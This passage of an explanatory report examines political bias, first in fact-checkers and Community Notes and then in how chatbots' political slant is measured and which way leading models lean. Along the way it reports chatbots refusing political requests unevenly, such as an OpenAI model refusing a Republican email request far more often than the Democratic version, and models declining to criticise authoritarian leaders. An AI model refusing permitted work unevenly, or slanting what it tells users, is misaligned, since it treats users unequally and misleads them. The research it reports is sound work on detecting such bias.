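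The count of one contradiction in 749 makes the fact-checkers look more consistent than they are, because it excludes the 59 differences of focus, some of which are the kind of case that worried Uscinski and Butler. For example, Snopes rated as false a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, because their salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly false" rather than false because their office budgets had gone up.

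The software also made matching errors. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Lim's hand-matched statements, it found 69% of the true matches, and a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. Most claims that fact-checkers examine turn out to be false, so two unrelated claims will often get the same rating by chance, and some of the 521 agreements may be between claims that were wrongly matched. Even so, the two organisations clearly don't often reach opposite verdicts on the same claim.

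Human fact-checkers may favour one side more often on broad political disputes. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three fact-checkers on climate change, racism and the national debt. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

### Whose statements do they check?

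If fact-checkers mostly agree about the same claim, bias is more likely to lie in which claims they choose to check. The small overlap Lim found shows how much freedom they have in choosing, although the overlap can be much larger for one famous politician. Markowitz and colleagues found that the *Washington Post* had also checked 77.4% of the statements by President Trump that PolitiFact rated "half true" or worse. The *Post* had tried to record every false or misleading claim of his first term and recorded 30,573. The two organisations' choices differed in a similar way in the first 100 days of Joe Biden's presidency, which gives no sign that the president's party mattered.

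*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many it never checked. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Party leaders got about two more checks a year than other members. With leadership, media coverage and the quality of members' Facebook posts held constant, Republicans got 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

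This is good evidence against a large bias in whom PolitiFact checks, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The margin of error runs from 0.09 fewer checks for Republicans to 0.16 more, and the average member received only 0.38 a year. The study also covers only Congress, whereas PolitiFact's much larger Republican total in 2009–2013 includes the 2012 presidential primaries, when many Republicans were running and President Obama had no serious challenger.

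Fact-checkers can also favour one side through the statements they choose, for example by checking ten claims from each party but picking one side's wildest claims and the other's safest. Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Both Judge and Party?*, found signs of this in France, where the main fact-checkers belong to news outlets. Using articles from the six largest general-interest fact-checkers up to July 2021, he compared the politics of the people and groups they checked with the slant of their parent outlets. The fact-checkers were less likely to check people on their own side, and when they did, they were more likely to choose statements that they then rated correct. Those with connections to the government checked the governing party less often. The differences between fact-checkers grew before elections, and American data gave similar results.

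This is the strongest evidence that fact-checkers' politics affect their work, because all six fact-checkers could choose from the same statements by French politicians. But like Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper scores, it doesn't show which of the six, if any, is neutral. Developers train AI fact-checkers on such articles, so a lopsided choice of claims may carry over to the AI.

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois use game theory to try to infer a fact-checker's motives from the published totals. In their model, two politicians decide whether to invent a fact when they have no true one, and a fact-checker picks one of them to check. If the fact-checker wants only to catch falsehoods and doesn't care whose, he will check the politician who lies more, and she will become more careful. This continues until both are equally likely to be lying, so an impartial fact-checker should find the same share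 of falsehoods on both sides, whereas PolitiFact found 69% and 56%.

The model allows two explanations for the gap. The fact-checker may be strongly biased towards Democrats and enjoy both confirming their claims and refuting Republican ones. Or he may get slightly more satisfaction from catching Democrats in a false claim, so they become more careful and are caught less often. The second explanation also requires that Republicans more often lack a true fact to report and that being caught causes little embarrassment. A party with a good record is therefore not necessarily the one the fact-checker likes.

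The case against impartiality is weaker because it relies on a model in which all voters believe the fact-checker, so a politician caught lying loses the election. Real politicians whose supporters distrust PolitiFact have much less reason to become careful, so an impartial fact-checker could go on finding more falsehoods on one side for years.

### Judges who are not journalists

Researchers need judges from outside the profession to answer Uscinski's objection about shared bias, and laypeople are a reasonable choice. The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, describes a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated articles about as well as professional fact-checkers. The professionals were not very consistent themselves, since three of them agreed unanimously on only 49.3% of 207 articles.

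Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. Twitter later suspended Trump supporters at a much higher rate than Biden supporters, but the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This remained true when politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites, and even when all the raters were Republicans. A platform that enforced a neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have penalised more conservatives than liberals.

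The Republican raters' judgments make it hard to dismiss the difference as liberal prejudice. But the raters judged whole sites rather than the stories people shared, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. Raters may also distrust sites they have never heard of. If conservatives shared more links to obscure sites than liberals did, some of the difference would reflect how well known the sites were.

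Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), avoids this problem because its users judge individual posts. A volunteer writes a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful. X does not simply count the votes, because a large group of partisans could then attach notes to all their opponents' posts. Its algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

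rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes. The algorithm infers each user's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, from their past ratings, and *f*ₙ measures how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. *i*ₙ is the support that viewpoint does not explain, and X displays a note only if *i*ₙ is high. If left-leaning users rate a note highly and right-leaning users rate it poorly, the last term accounts for most of its support and *i*ₙ stays low.

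In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts that person followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
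| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The imbalance was greatest for posts about health, where 82% of the helpful notes were on Republicans' posts, and smallest for posts about the economy, where 64% were.

In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats wrote more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022, so posting volume does not explain the imbalance. An excess of Democratic note-writers could explain why 60% of proposed notes were on Republicans' posts, but the requirement for agreement across viewpoints should then have reduced the imbalance among helpful notes. The imbalance was larger among those notes, so this is not a good explanation either.

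Renault and colleagues conclude that the raters' political bias can't explain the result, which goes a little too far. A note on a Republican's or Democrat's post needs support from raters who usually side with that person's party. If right-leaning raters were more willing than left-leaning raters to admit their own side's mistakes, Republicans would receive more notes rated helpful even if both sides were equally accurate. Volunteers also choose which posts to write notes about, which can affect the totals. They probably notice popular posts most, and we can't tell from a random sample of all posts which party wrote more of the popular ones.

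However, only a large difference in candour or popularity could produce the whole gap, and neither would explain why Republican raters also gave low ratings to the news sites that conservatives shared on Twitter. The most likely explanation is that Republicans on American social media shared more misleading material than Democrats in these years, though the factor of 2.3 is too uncertain a measure of how much more.

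People who post on X are not representative of their party's voters, and even less so of its politicians, so these results can't confirm PolitiFact's ratings of speeches and debates. A real difference between the parties also wouldn't rule out bias among fact-checkers. In the invented example, 55% of the Farmers' statements and 45% of the City Party's might actually be false, and a biased selection of claims could widen that gap to the published 60% and 40%.

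## How is a chatbot's political slant measured, and which way do chatbots lean?

By American standards, most leading chatbots lean left on contested political questions. The size of that lean is much less certain, because different tests give different results. In June 2026, an OpenAI model gave only left-leaning arguments in about 80% of its answers to a newspaper's test. A few weeks later, in a Swedish study, an OpenAI model wrote balanced texts on more issues than any of its five rivals. Both results can be right, because the testers asked for different things and counted different things as neutral.

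### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a chatbot a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online one, asks how far people agree with statements such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". It turns the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian. In 2024 David Rozado gave political tests to 24 language models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All of them gave largely "Progressive", "Democratic" and "Green" answers, according to AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024).

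Later quizzes gave similar results. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families with statements from candidate tests, which match voters with politicians. The answers placed every model at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them openly political, with quizzes. Only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

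Quizzes are quick to score and allow a direct comparison with human respondents. But Röttger and colleagues (2024) objected that testers usually force the model to pick one of the listed options, and that models often answer differently when they can reply in their own words. Someone who asks a chatbot about sex outside marriage, for example, might get three paragraphs on how religions differ, which a multiple-choice quiz can't record. The order of the options can also matter, so a model may respond differently to "do you agree or disagree" than to "do you disagree or agree". Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite three research teams that independently found this kind of sensitivity to wording.

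Random noise of this sort can't fully explain the results, because it would scatter models on both sides of the centre, and all of Rozado's models fell on one side. But a tendency to agree with quiz statements could shift them all the same way if more of the statements were left-wing than right-wing. A quiz score also describes only one version of a model. According to Mind Matters (2024), Rozado found it fairly easy to move a model to a chosen political position by training it further on a small amount of selected text.

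### Readers' ratings

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had ordinary readers judge the slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs, which produced about 180,000 judgements. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least, with OpenAI's lean four times as large. Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second-largest perceived lean to the left.

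Republicans and Democrats agreed on the direction of the slant, even though partisans often see bias against their own side, as the British poll about the BBC showed. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was larger. Democrats had no obvious motive to report a left-leaning slant, so this agreement is some of the best evidence that the models of that time did lean left.

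Readers' ratings measure how slanted an answer seems to them. Asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers reasonably saw this as left-leaning. But they might also see slant in a plain statement of fact that embarrasses one party, and Hall concedes that what users find neutral may not be correct. Surveys of this size also cost too much to repeat for every new model.

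### Answers in 30 words

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) ran a simpler version of this test for the *Washington Post*. It used more than two dozen questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. AInauten's summary of the test, also titled *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, lists the OpenAI and Google models as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for Claude come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

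| Model | Answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Only left-leaning in 80%, only right-leaning once |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Only left-leaning in 43%, both sides in 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Both sides in more than 90% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but still more left-leaning ones |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | A left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one |

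GPT-5.5 endorsed replacing the Electoral College with a national popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer healthcare. DeepSeek's model was almost as one-sided. Arya's result is perhaps the most surprising, because Gab says it built the model on "conservative principles".

Schaul asked each question five times, and the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable, so the results were not just chance. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers that Gemini occasionally gave. Anthropic objected that few people use its products this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The objection has some force, because a model limited to 30 words must use half of them to present the other side, and one that would normally add two paragraphs of counterarguments may just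 answer the question. But Gemini managed to present both sides within the limit. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the same instructions with a longer limit, and their respondents also rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, so brevity can't fully explain the results.

The scoring uses the equal-treatment baseline, so it treats an answer with arguments from both sides as neutral. That works well enough for a question about the Electoral College, but less well for one that asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. If opposing conquest counts as the left-leaning position, every other model was scored as more slanted for not offering one, even though few people in either party would want a chatbot to argue for conquest.

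These percentages describe models that companies have since replaced. OpenAI has released GPT-6 models, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, Opus 5.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

AI companies also test their own models, usually by having a language model judge longer answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version opens with the claim that the country "is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 checks each answer for five kinds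 of bias.

| Kind of bias | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political language |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side when several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side |
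| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a good reason |

OpenAI found that when its models showed bias, they mostly expressed personal opinions, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's political stance. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view. This breakdown is more useful than a single left-right score because it shows which habit a developer would have to correct.

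Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. It is hard to say whether 0.1 is a lot, since even the sample answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Like Greenstein and Zhu's bias figure for encyclopedias, the scale measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it can't show which way ChatGPT leans. The closest evidence on direction is OpenAI's finding that charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones.

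OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses concern recipes, homework and computer code, so the figure understates how common bias is in political ones. OpenAI doesn't give the political share, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, biased responses would make up less than 0.2% of the political ones. That is still far below the *Post*'s 80%, but the political conversations in Anthropic's count include following the news and dealing with government services, and few of them would call for a verdict on the Electoral College.

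The test leaves out web search. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the prompts, supplied the judge and tested only its own models. None of this makes the results wrong, but an outsider can't use them to compare ChatGPT with its competitors.

### Anthropic's mirror-image requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares chatbots from different companies. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair makes the same request from opposite political sides. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair of answers would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

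Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. The judge also recorded how often each model refused a request and how often it mentioned opposing views. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers.

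The comparison was not quite fair because the Claude models ran with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before a conversation starts, that told them to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so some of the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may come from the instructions. Gemini's 97% is more impressive because it had no such instructions.

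Newer Claude models score near the top of Anthropic's even-handedness scale. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a largely AI-run website, reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scores of 99% in October 2026. The site also ran its own test with 36 mirror-prompt pairs. Two judges from other companies rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 and 36 of the pairs, and Haiku 5.5 on 34 and 35. With so few pairs, the margins of error extend as low as 82%, so the test only weakly supports the 99% score.

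The same site found a clearer asymmetry in an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, which refused the Republican version of one email request in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If the model treated both versions alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. This is decent evidence about that one request, but it doesn't show how the model handles politics in general.

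Mirror-image requests show whether a chatbot will argue for either side when the user picks the side. However many pairs are tested, they don't show which side it takes when the user leaves the choice open. A chatbot could write excellent essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolition to everyone who asked for its view.

### A worked example

Anthropic reports the share of pairs that pass. Another common summary is the standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the pooled standard deviation (how much scores typically vary within each group). The two summaries can give opposite impressions of the same chatbot.

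Suppose a tester asks each of two chatbots to write a left-wing and a right-wing essay on each of five topics. A judge marks every essay out of 10 for quality, and a chatbot's two essays on a topic count as even-handed if their marks differ by no more than one point.

| Topic | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tax | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Gun licences | 9 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
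| Rent control | 7 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Border wall | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| School vouchers | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Every one of Chatbot A's pairs passes, so it is 100% even-handed. To find its standardised difference, the tester first works out how much the marks vary. The left-wing essays lie 2, 2, 0, −2 and −2 points from their mean of 7. The squares of these numbers add up to 16, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of essays) gives a variance of 4. The right-wing essays also have a variance of 4. With *L* for left and *R* for right, and equal numbers of essays on each side, the formula is

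*d* = (mean*_L* − mean*_R*) / √((variance*_L* + variance*_R*) / 2)

which gives (7 − 6) / √4 = 0.5. Chatbot A's left-wing essays are better by half a standard deviation, a gap that researchers usually call medium-sized.

Chatbot B has only one even-handed pair, so its pass rate is 20%. Its standardised difference is zero, because it favours the left on two topics and the right on two others by the same amount. A tester who reported only pass rates would prefer Chatbot A, and one who reported only standardised differences would prefer Chatbot B. Chatbot B is a poor choice for someone who wants to know about border walls, even though its slants average out to zero.

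The standardised difference also depends on how much the essays vary. If Chatbot A's marks had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, the same one-point gap would give *d* = 2, so it helps to report the gap in the original units too. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT's memory of a user affects its answers, reports both. The difference in slant between personalised and unpersonalised answers was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two unpersonalised answers, which is only about 0.1 points on the audit's seven-point scale.

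### Can a language model judge slant?

Thousands of long answers are too many for people to rate, so most recent tests depend on LLM judges. These judges usually agree with each other. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

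High agreement is less impressive when most pairs pass. The six models in Anthropic's test passed about 90% of their pairs on average. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so real agreement of 92% removes only a little over half of the disagreement expected by chance. If the human raters also passed 90%, they agreed barely more often than chance, which reflects the vagueness of "even-handed" as much as the raters' judgment.

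Some disagreements between judges are about what neutrality means. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two companies' judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude failed such pairs because only one side had received a real argument. Claude's reading seems better, since a user who asked for an essay and got a platitude has not been treated equally.

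Anthropic also compared the two judges' even-handedness scores for the six models and found a correlation of 0.86. Six models are a very small sample, as were the six newspapers that Groseclose compared. Because Llama 4 scored so far below the others, the correlation could be high even if the judges agreed on little besides Llama 4.

Two judges can also agree because they share a bias, as Uscinski argued about fact-checkers. That worry is at least as reasonable for language models, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Agreement with people would be better evidence, and the results on that are mixed. In Schaul's test, an OpenAI model matched the reporter's labels in 98% of cases, but it only had to identify whether an answer contained a left-leaning or right-leaning argument. Language models did poorly when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked them to predict whether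 people would find an answer slanted. Wessel and colleagues found that language models were more sensitive than people to how the task defined political bias.

LLM judges can therefore detect a large gap between two chatbots, such as the one between Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they are not good enough to rank Gemini at 97% above Claude at 94%. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT sensibly used judges from two companies and did not tell them which answers were personalised.

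### Votes and party texts

American tests usually cover only two political sides. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared models with real parties in three countries. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, and removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language. They then told each model to vote "for" or "against" each motion, and also let it abstain on the Spanish ones.

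Chen and colleagues placed the models on a political map using an existing survey in which experts had scored the parties on economics and on social values. They fitted a formula that predicts a party's scores from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its position from the others, the predictions accounted for 81–97% of the variation in the experts' scores.

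The models clustered around the centre-left. In Norway they were near the progressive parties, and in Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre, well away from the conservative PP and the far-right Vox. The label "left-leaning" fits the Dutch result less clearly, because the models scored roughly 4–6 on the economic scale, where 5 is the midpoint, and about 5–6 on social values, where the progressive parties scored 1–2.

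This method replaces a few dozen quiz questions with thousands of real decisions, but the answers are still forced choices. A model that tends to say "for" will resemble whichever parties vote for most motions, and governing parties reject many opposition motions. A model that voted almost at random would probably land near the middle of the map, because its votes would match no party's pattern. The cluster could therefore reflect weak judgement as well as moderate politics. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested were small, and all are now old (they include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2), so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

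Lerner and Yvon avoid asking the model anything. They measure how well it predicts the texts of different parties, on the principle that a fair model should predict all of them equally well. Their measures include perplexity, which for a text *t* of *L* word-pieces is

perplexity(*t*) = 2^(−(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*))

where *P*(*t*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. If a model gave every word-piece a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time. A lower number means that the text surprised the model less.

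Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how well ten language models predicted their manifestos in ten languages. The least predictable family in each language got 0 points and the most predictable got 4, so a fair model would give each family an average of 2. Across the models, social democrats averaged 3.0–3.3, conservatives 2.4–3.1, socialists and other left-wing parties 1.5–2.2, and nationalists 0.4–0.8. Conservatives scored higher than socialists, so the models leaned more towards established parties than towards the left.

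A model can predict a text well without favoring its views, and a party may score badly because it uses unusual words or because fewer people write like it. But Lerner and Yvon found that the models also tended to produce worse translations of speeches from less predictable parties. A reader could therefore get a worse translation of a nationalist politician's speech even if the model didn't lean for or against nationalism.

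### 148,000 texts about Swedish politics

People more often ask a chatbot to write something than to fill in a quiz, so Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested writing tasks in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They gave six models 77 tasks, such as policy briefs, speeches and social media posts, on each of 107 issues from the Swedish election of September 2026. Each task had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version. The researchers ran 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in all, in July and August.

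An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades, from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (only arguments against), with refusals counted separately. A model's position on an issue is its average grade. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts graded +2, one graded +1, 25 graded 0, 17 graded −1 and 20 graded −2:

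(11 × 2 + 1 − 17 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with the eight parties in parliament, using the parties' answers to online voter guides on 97 of the issues. The table gives the average distance from each of four of those parties, ordered from left to right. A smaller number means a closer match.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
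|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Five of the models were about as far from the Left Party as from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents these results as showing that most models sit near the middle of Swedish politics.

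The party distances are weaker evidence for that than they look. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be one point from a party that partly agreed with a proposal and two points from one that fully agreed. The party with the mildest positions would come out closest, whatever its politics. This may partly explain why a large, moderate party did so well.

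Many of the "neutral" prompts were not neutral either. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that responds with one-sided praise of the euro is just following the prompt. This kind of wording probably helps explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues, although they included leaving NATO and leaving the EU. On average, the five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which are proposals from opposite political camps.

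Grok was more favourable than the other models to deporting people with dual citizenship, banning burqas in public, imprisoning children and requiring teachers and health workers to report undocumented migrants. But it also wrote one-sided texts in favour of more proposals than any other model (50 of the 107), so some of its apparent conservatism may be a greater tendency to support whatever the prompt proposed. That tendency would not explain why Grok opposed a third legal gender, which the other models supported. This opposition and Grok's greater distance from the Left Party suggest that it is to the right of the other models in Swedish, though by less than its support for those policies implies.

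Human coders had not yet finished checking the judge's grades when the paper appeared. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the United States found that all the models it tested were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The two results are compatible because Sweden's political centre is to the left of America's.

### Western and authoritarian leaders

A test built around left and right can miss other kinds of slant. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that leading chatbots are far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The finding raised fears that AI spreads state censorship to other countries.

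This gap is hard to defend under any reasonable definition of neutrality. Equal treatment would require chatbots to criticise both kinds of leader equally readily, and following the evidence would usually require more criticism of leaders who jail journalists and opponents. However, a chatbot that is reluctant to criticise can still be accurate. It may decline to write a satirical poem about a dictator but correctly report how many opponents he has imprisoned.

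### Why the results differ

The same company's models can look very different from one test to another. The table compares three companies, though each test used different versions of their models.

| Company | Readers' ratings (2025) | 30-word answers (June 2026) | Mirror-image requests (November 2025) | Swedish issues with mostly balanced texts (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 80% only left-leaning | 89% even-handed | 77 of 107 |
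| Google | Close to neutral | Over 90% both sides | 97% even-handed | 43 of 107 |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | More left than right | 96% even-handed | 9 of 107 |

Much of the difference comes from the task. In the 30-word test, models answered questions such as whether to abolish the Electoral College, and OpenAI's model usually argued for one side. In the Swedish study, models could write up to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), and OpenAI's model usually gave arguments for and against. In Anthropic's test, the user specified the side, so a model could pass by following the request, whatever it would have written unprompted. Grok was even-handed on 96% of the mirror-image requests because it argued readily for either side. That readiness may also explain why it wrote balanced texts on only nine issues in the Swedish study.

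The measured slant also depends on the baseline. Schaul and Anthropic count equal treatment as neutral, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall count whatever American readers see as neutral, and Bruinsma and colleagues compare models with Swedish parties. Chatbots also change over time. xAI has changed Grok more than other companies have changed their chatbots, so the Grok that readers rated as strongly left-leaning in 2025 differs from the one that wrote about Swedish migration policy in 2026.

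A few patterns hold despite these differences. Most mainstream models lean left by American standards when they have to take a side, and Google's lean left the least. Grok now gives more right-leaning answers than its rivals do, but its answers to American questions still lean left more often than right. When users ask for arguments for one side, the leading models argue either side almost equally well.

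### Opinions and accuracy

None of these tests checks whether the answers are true. Most of the questions ask what someone should do, and a model that answers that the death penalty should be abolished has not made a factual mistake. Anthropic's judge checks whether both essays offer evidence of similar strength, but on some topics one side has better evidence, so accurate essays would not offer equally strong evidence.

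A model's opinions can still affect which facts it selects. For example, a model that favours abolition might leave out studies that found a deterrent effect. But a left-leaning or neutral score doesn't show whether the model has done this.

Suppose two chatbots are asked about a $15 minimum wage. One recommends it and accurately reports that some studies found job losses and others found none. The other takes no position and sets out the values on each side, but falsely adds that no study has ever found job losses. An opinion test would record the first answer as left-leaning and the second as neutral, although only the second would misinform the reader.

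## Do language models misjudge facts in one political direction?

Researchers can detect directional error only by examining a model's factual mistakes, because tests of its opinions can't reveal it. A mistake favors the left when the model accepts a false claim that suits the left or rejects a true one that suits the right, and it favors the right when the model does the reverse.

A count of the mistakes that help each side depends on which claims the researcher chooses, as PolitiFact's totals depend on which claims it checks. If the claims that suit the left are harder to judge, an even-handed model will make more mistakes about them. Some researchers avoid this problem with minimal pairs, which are two versions of a claim that differ only in one politically loaded word or in who is speaking. Neither change should affect whether the claim is true, so a model that accepts one version and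 rejects the other must be wrong about one of them, even if the researcher doesn't know which. This test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that called every claim true would pass it.

### Swapping a single word

In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in German. They collected pairs of words that name the same thing with different political overtones, such as "social contributions" and "mandatory contributions" for payments into social insurance. They then searched news articles, tweets and fact-checks for claims that contained one word of a pair and swapped in the other. Of 3,677 claims, they kept the 930 that two annotators judged to have the same factual meaning after the swap. Five annotators recorded whether each new word moved the claim to the left or right, and whether it was judgmental, like "dirt slingers" for coal power plants.

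Six models labelled each version true or false three times. Judgmental words made all six less likely to label a version true. Political direction had a statistically significant effect in only three models, and the direction of the effect varied. Llama 4 Maverick favoured left-leaning wording. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Llama 3.3 favoured left-leaning wording, but when prompted to evaluate the claim objectively, it favoured right-leaning wording on economic topics.

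To separate these influences, Jakob and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, in which the probability of a "true" verdict is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

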